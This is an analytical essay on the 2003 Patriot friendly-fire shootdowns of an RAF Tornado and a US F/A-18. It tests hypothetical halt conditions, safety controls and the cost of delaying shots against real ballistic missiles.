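Investigators of the USS Gettysburg shooting concluded that action at several levels could have prevented it. Enough is public about the two Patriot losses to examine the same question more systematically, and the table checks both against the same seven halt conditions. Its answers are reconstructed from public sources, and no investigation published such a comparison.

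The column on stopping the shot assumes that the rule existed, that it barred a launch until someone had cleared the track, and that people obeyed it. In the Tornado case, the battery's crew had to see the data in time, while in the F/A-18 case it was mainly the battalion command post that had to.

| Halt condition | Loss | Did the data exist? | Visible in time? | Would it probably have stopped the shot? | Evidence |
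|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat type not expected from Iraq | Tornado | Yes, in intelligence on Iraq | Yes, if loaded or briefed beforehand | Yes | Fair |
| | F/A-18 | Yes | Yes | No, crews expected ballistic missiles | Good |
| Missing IFF codes or data links | Tornado | Yes | Yes, before any track appeared | Yes, if it suspended self-defence fire | Good |
| | F/A-18 | Partly: Raytheon said Patriot had no link to AWACS | Yes, beforehand | Only if the rule covered links outside Patriot | Weak |
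| No confirmation from an independent sensor | Tornado | Probably | No, the radio relay was too slow | Yes, but it would have stopped a justified shot too | Fair |
| | F/A-18 | AWACS had the aircraft; satellite data unknown | Unknown | Probably, if a second Patriot radar did not count | Weak |
| Track on a published return route | Tornado | Yes | Probably not on the display | Yes, if the crew had the route | Good on the route, fair on the display |
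| | F/A-18 | Probably, with air controllers | No evidence that it was | Unlikely if the track was false | Weak |
| Implausible launch or impact point | Tornado | Perhaps: no known launching aircraft | Unknown | Perhaps | Weak |
| | F/A-18 | Yes, calculated from the track | Yes | No, both points looked plausible | Fair |
| Classification not stable for a set time | Tornado | Yes, after a delay | Yes, if the crew waited | Probably | Good |
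| | F/A-18 | Depends on what the radar was following | Unknown | Unclear | Weak |
| False tracks already reported nearby | Tornado | Yes, but of ballistic missiles | Unknown for this battery | Perhaps | Fair |
| | F/A-18 | Yes | Yes, the battalion wrote daily reports | Perhaps | Fair |

The evidence is weaker for the F/A-18 because nobody outside the government knows what the radars were tracking. Even the Defense Science Board, which had classified briefings on both losses, wrote that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

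### A wrong label and a track with perhaps nothing behind it

Most of the conditions had a reasonable chance of saving the Tornado, because a real aircraft was flying where the radar showed one, and almost any further information about it would have suggested that it was friendly. A reply on a second IFF mode, a map of the return route or a few more seconds of flight might each have corrected its classification.

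The condition on missing equipment would have required the least from the crew that night, because someone could have decided hours before ZG710 appeared that a battery without a data link or Mode 1 codes must not fire at supposed anti-radiation missiles on its own authority. The Cove makes a similar recommendation, that an air defence unit without digital links should operate only under the strictest self-defence rules. Those rules would have to define an attack carefully. If a missile symbol heading for the radar still counted as an attack, the crew could have fired without breaking them.

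A check for unexpected threat types depends on knowing which anti-radiation missiles Iraq had, if any, and the RAF board's public summary does not list them. If Iraq had some, the software would have needed to compare the track with those models instead of rejecting the whole category. The Tornado might well not have matched any of them, since Postol put its speed at less than half that of a HARM.

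A crew could also have asked where the supposed missile had come from, since the kind of anti-radiation missile they feared is launched from an aircraft. But according to The Cove, the coalition did not know how far Iraq could use crewed aircraft against its air forces, and a battery relying on its own radar might not have seen the launching aircraft. The absence of a known launcher was a reason for doubt, but hardly enough on its own to justify holding fire.

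If the track in the F/A-18 engagement was false, the most useful check would have been whether Iraq had launched anything. Learning more about the target could not have corrected the battalion's mistake, because there was no missile there. A satellite or a different type of radar might have shown whether there had been a launch, but a second Patriot radar open to the same interference would not have.

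A rule that required "one other source" would have allowed the shot, because a second battery had reported the missile. An effective rule would have excluded any sensor that used the same kind of radar or received its tracks from the first battery. It would also have had to account for the unexplained "further corroboration" that Riggs's sources described. If that corroboration came from a real launch warning, even an independent check might have supported the wrong decision.

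Whether the stability condition would have halted this engagement depends on unresolved facts. According to CNA, Patriot classed White's aircraft as unknown before labelling it a missile. A radar may need a few seconds to settle on a label, but a ballistic missile does not first cruise like an aircraft. Software that stored earlier labels could have flagged such a change without imposing a delay.

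But Riggs also reports that the command post's display showed both a missile track and a separate target marked unknown. That fits Postol's explanation that a ghost target appeared beyond a real aircraft. The ghost might have looked like a missile from the start, and then a rule about changed labels would not have applied to it. A waiting period would have helped only if the interference faded before the period ended.

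### Controls proposed for the Tornado's battery

McCarthy made the most detailed public proposal for preventing a repeat of the Tornado's loss. He analysed the loss using STAMP, a method developed by Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who supervised his thesis. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to enforce limits on how a system behaves, so it can find a cause even when no part has broken.

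McCarthy began with three hazards: a friendly aircraft flies within a battery's range, the battery fails to identify it, and the battery engages it. He concluded that nobody could remove the first hazard, since aircraft and missile batteries had to share the area to do their jobs. His proposals therefore mostly concern the other two:

- set operating criteria for a battery cut off from its battalion, such as having every IFF mode working;
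- match the anti-radiation missile criteria to the region, and send them by another route if the data link is down;
- test each aircraft's IFF after take-off and whenever a new controller takes over, using codes from an independent source;
- define safe corridors and weapon control volumes (blocks of airspace with their own firing rules) that every system can display and honour;
- train crews to judge a track independently of its label and to override the label when it is wrong.

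The proposal for isolated batteries comes closest to a halt condition. But McCarthy does not specify what should happen when a battery fails to meet the criteria. It might shut down, switch to semi-automatic mode or lose only its authority to fire at anti-radiation missiles. The risk to the troops the battery protects differs greatly among these options, and the last would have been enough to save ZG710.

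His requirement that systems "honour" a corridor also goes further than showing it on a display, where the crew may overlook it in the minute they have. Software that honours the corridor could refuse to fire automatically at a track inside it, or require the operator to give a reason for firing.

McCarthy also warns that an aircraft can give a correct IFF reply on Mode 1 and none on Mode 4, which leaves the Patriot crew with conflicting evidence. If the Tornado's Mode 1 was still working, a battery with the right codes would have faced that conflict. A rule to hold fire after one valid reply would have protected the Tornado's crew, at the risk of trusting an enemy who had copied the unencrypted code.

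McCarthy did not analyse the F/A-18 loss, and his controls do not transfer easily to it. His first safety limit requires the system to identify friendly aircraft as friendly, so it applies only when a track represents an aircraft. To cover a false track, he would have needed another limit, such as a ban on firing without evidence that an object exists. His requirement that operators be able to end an engagement applies to both losses, but the operators near Karbala had only about ten seconds after launch to do so.

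### Why no condition fired

The software's broad criteria for identifying missiles hid how unlike a missile the Tornado was. According to public descriptions, the system gave a track that barely met the criteria the same symbol as a typical missile, so even an accurate measurement of the Tornado's low speed would not have made the label look less certain.

Faults in the battery's own equipment had no effect on its authority to fire either. Each missing source of information removed a possible reason to hold fire without raising the standard of evidence for shooting. McCarthy found it unclear whether the battalion had considered the risk of misidentifying an aircraft when it let the battery operate alone. He suggests the battalion may have relied on IFF to identify friendly aircraft.

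The all-or-nothing design of automatic mode, which Hawley criticised, also made it hard to add a more selective rule. A rule that halted fire on one suspicious track would have to leave the battery free to engage others, and launcher standby could not do that.

Crews had also learned to react fast and trust the result, so they were unlikely to halt an engagement on their own initiative. Commanders could have changed this after the first loss. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper that draws on Scharre's book, writes that the Army kept Patriot under automatic control because the threat had not changed and another incident seemed unlikely. The Iraqi missile threat was indeed the same, but the first reason left out the evidence about Patriot, which had become much worse.

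STAMP is one way to separate these failures. Someone who controls a dangerous process needs information about it and a rule or power to act on that information. Either the information or the rule or power can be missing, and people can also fail to follow an existing rule.

- **The signal never reached the person who needed it.** The Tornado's crew had no warning that their transponder had failed. The battalion near Karbala apparently did not have the AWACS identification of White's aircraft.
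- **The signal was present but had no rule attached.** The Tornado's battery knew that it lacked a data link. White's battalion knew about false missile tracks. Neither fact automatically restricted fire.
- **A rule existed but people apparently did not follow it.** If Raytheon described the Navy letter accurately, the tactical director had to call up the track's detailed data before firing and did not.

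The distinction matters because the remedies differ in cost and speed. Giving the Tornado's crew a reliable warning required changes to the aircraft, and connecting AWACS to Patriot required new links and software. Restricting a battery with missing codes required only an order, which commanders could have sent over the radio relay. For the neglected check, the Army could have trained crews to do it routinely or changed the software to keep launchers from coming to ready until someone had opened the data.

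On 3 April, the day after White was shot down, Echo Battery's officers held fire on fifteen supposed missiles, showing that people could act on warning signals without a written rule. Fifteen missiles at once was suspicious in itself, since Iraq fired at least 23 in the entire war. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

### What a halt would have cost against real missiles

A halt can kill people if it delays a shot at a real missile, and Patriot's record in 2003 makes this a serious objection. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. According to the Defense Science Board, none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. Riggs reports that Army commanders credited the first of these engagements, on 20 March, with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

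That first engagement is a problem for any rule based on false tracks. Crews in Kuwait were already reporting false tracks, so a rule that stopped every shot wherever others had seen them would have stopped that shot too.

The checks on threat type and return route would rarely have delayed shots at Iraq's nine missiles, because ballistic missiles were the expected threat and did not follow the routes of returning jets. The requirement for an independent sensor might often have blocked those shots, since the Army expected Patriot to be the only system that could detect short-range missiles in Kuwait. The conditions most relevant to White's death were therefore the most likely to interfere with missile defence, while most of those that might have saved the Tornado would hardly have affected it.

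A compulsory pause could lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if it let few missiles through. Suppose it gave each of the nine missiles an extra 5 per cent chance of getting through. On average, 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 more missiles would get through. Even if the pause was certain to save White, more people would die than without it if each such missile killed more than about two people on average. The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran in 1991 killed 28. At that rate, the pause would save lives overall only if it added less than 0.4 per cent to each missile's chance of getting through. Many missiles land where nobody is, so 28 is too high for an average, but the margin for delay is small.

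Delaying a launch also lowers the interception and shrinks the protected area, so a pause could cause harm even if the battery still hit its target. The Defense Science Board explains that the coalition wanted Patriot to hit missiles at high altitude, because they might carry chemical warheads, and to protect large areas. These goals made even slow Iraqi missiles "somewhat stressing targets".

The figures in the next table are rough. They are for an incoming missile that flies straight at the battery and a Patriot missile that averages one kilometre a second. The anti-radiation missile flies at 0.6 kilometres a second and is 60 seconds from impact. The ballistic missile flies at 1.2 kilometres a second and is 40 seconds from impact, within the range of warning times on Postol's slides. If *T* is the time to impact, *w* the wait before firing, *v* the incoming missile's speed and *u* the Patriot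 missile's speed, the two missiles meet at a distance of *uv*(*T* − *w*) ÷ (*u* + *v*) from the battery.

| Wait before launch | Distance at which Patriot meets the anti-radiation missile | Distance at which Patriot meets the ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 km | 22 km |
| 10 seconds | 19 km | 16 km |
| 20 seconds | 15 km | 11 km |
| 30 seconds | 11 km | 5 km |

After a 20-second wait, a first shot at the anti-radiation missile would hit or miss with about 25 seconds left, which might allow another. A first shot at the ballistic missile after the same wait would leave only about nine seconds. These figures ignore changes in speed, curved flight paths and the time a battery needs to prepare a launch, so the actual margins would be smaller. The comparison still supports different rules for the two labels.

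### Conditions for self-defence shots alone

Commanders could have applied stricter rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles while leaving the defence against ballistic missiles unchanged. Wrongly holding fire would then have mainly endangered one radar and its crew, rather than a camp of several thousand people. The HARM that struck a Patriot radar near Najaf hurt nobody, but another such hit could, and a battery that loses its radar can no longer protect the troops around it.

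Four of the seven conditions suit such a rule, and each has a different cost.

| Condition for supposed anti-radiation missiles | Cost in time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does not match a missile Iraq is known to have | Almost none | A weapon that intelligence officers missed |
| Battery lacks codes or data links | None during the engagement | An isolated battery cannot defend itself |
| Track is on a published return route | Almost none | An enemy uses the route as cover |
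| Label has not stayed stable long enough | Perhaps 10 to 20 seconds | Less time for a second shot |

The equipment condition has the most serious consequence because an isolated battery can least expect help from others. Its commander could switch off the radar so that a missile could not home in on its signal, but that would leave the troops without cover. Moving the battery away from the return route, as the coroner's criticism implied, would have avoided this choice.

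For the stability condition, a commander could set a latest safe launch time instead of a fixed delay. The crew would hold fire until then, and could shoot if the track was still heading for the radar. This might well have saved the Tornado, if the label had changed by then.

A halt that expired in this way would preserve the right of self-defence, which is its main advantage over the Air Force's later order. Its weakness is that it would not protect against an error that lasted longer than the halt. If ZG710 had kept descending towards the radar until the halt expired, the crew would have fired with even more confidence.

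The rule would not have protected White if it covered only tracks labelled as anti-radiation missiles. The display near Karbala showed a predicted impact on Echo Battery's own position, so that shot was also self-defence in the ordinary sense. A rule covering every threat to the battery would have applied to it, but would also have delayed shots at real ballistic missiles aimed at the battery and the soldiers beside it. A less burdensome rule for such tracks could have required the crew to open the detailed data before bringing launchers to ready, but this would have stopped the shot only if the data showed an aircraft's speed.

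### Who clears the track after a halt

Halting an engagement helps only if the person who then decides has better information than the computer had. According to The Cove, the Patriot crew interrogated the Tornado a second time before firing, but the query went to the same transponder, which was not working.

Montgomery's example of the danger is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew controlled the firing decision themselves and shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. She also argues that human approval is becoming more dangerous as missiles get faster. In her fictional example, a destroyer whose captain has disabled automatic fire gets less than five seconds' warning of an attack by supersonic anti-ship missiles. That is far less time than the Tornado's crew had, but her argument applies with some force to the 30 to 45 seconds near Karbala.

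Drawing on military experience, CNA concludes that checks should happen earlier, so that people have fewer decisions to make under pressure. It cites changes that coalition forces made in Afghanistan from 2009, when planners began studying normal civilian activity before an operation. CNA found fewer civilian casualties and no apparent harm to the missions. This result is encouraging, but it is not direct evidence about air defence, because a planned ground operation allows much more preparation than an incoming missile.

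The Navy already did something like this with Aegis, whose crews write firing rules for the region they are heading to. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses Patriot and Aegis to show that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. The comparison suggests that the Army had a model for adapting an automated system to local conditions, although Aegis crews had more control over their rules than Patriot crews did.

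Early checks would have been particularly useful for the battery that shot down the Tornado, because its missing codes, the broad missile criteria and the nearby return route could all have been discovered before the aircraft took off. The battalion near Karbala could also have recorded how often pairs of its radars showed the same false missile, and separated or retuned those that did. But its batteries were moving with the army's advance, and interference measured at one site might have been completely different at the next.
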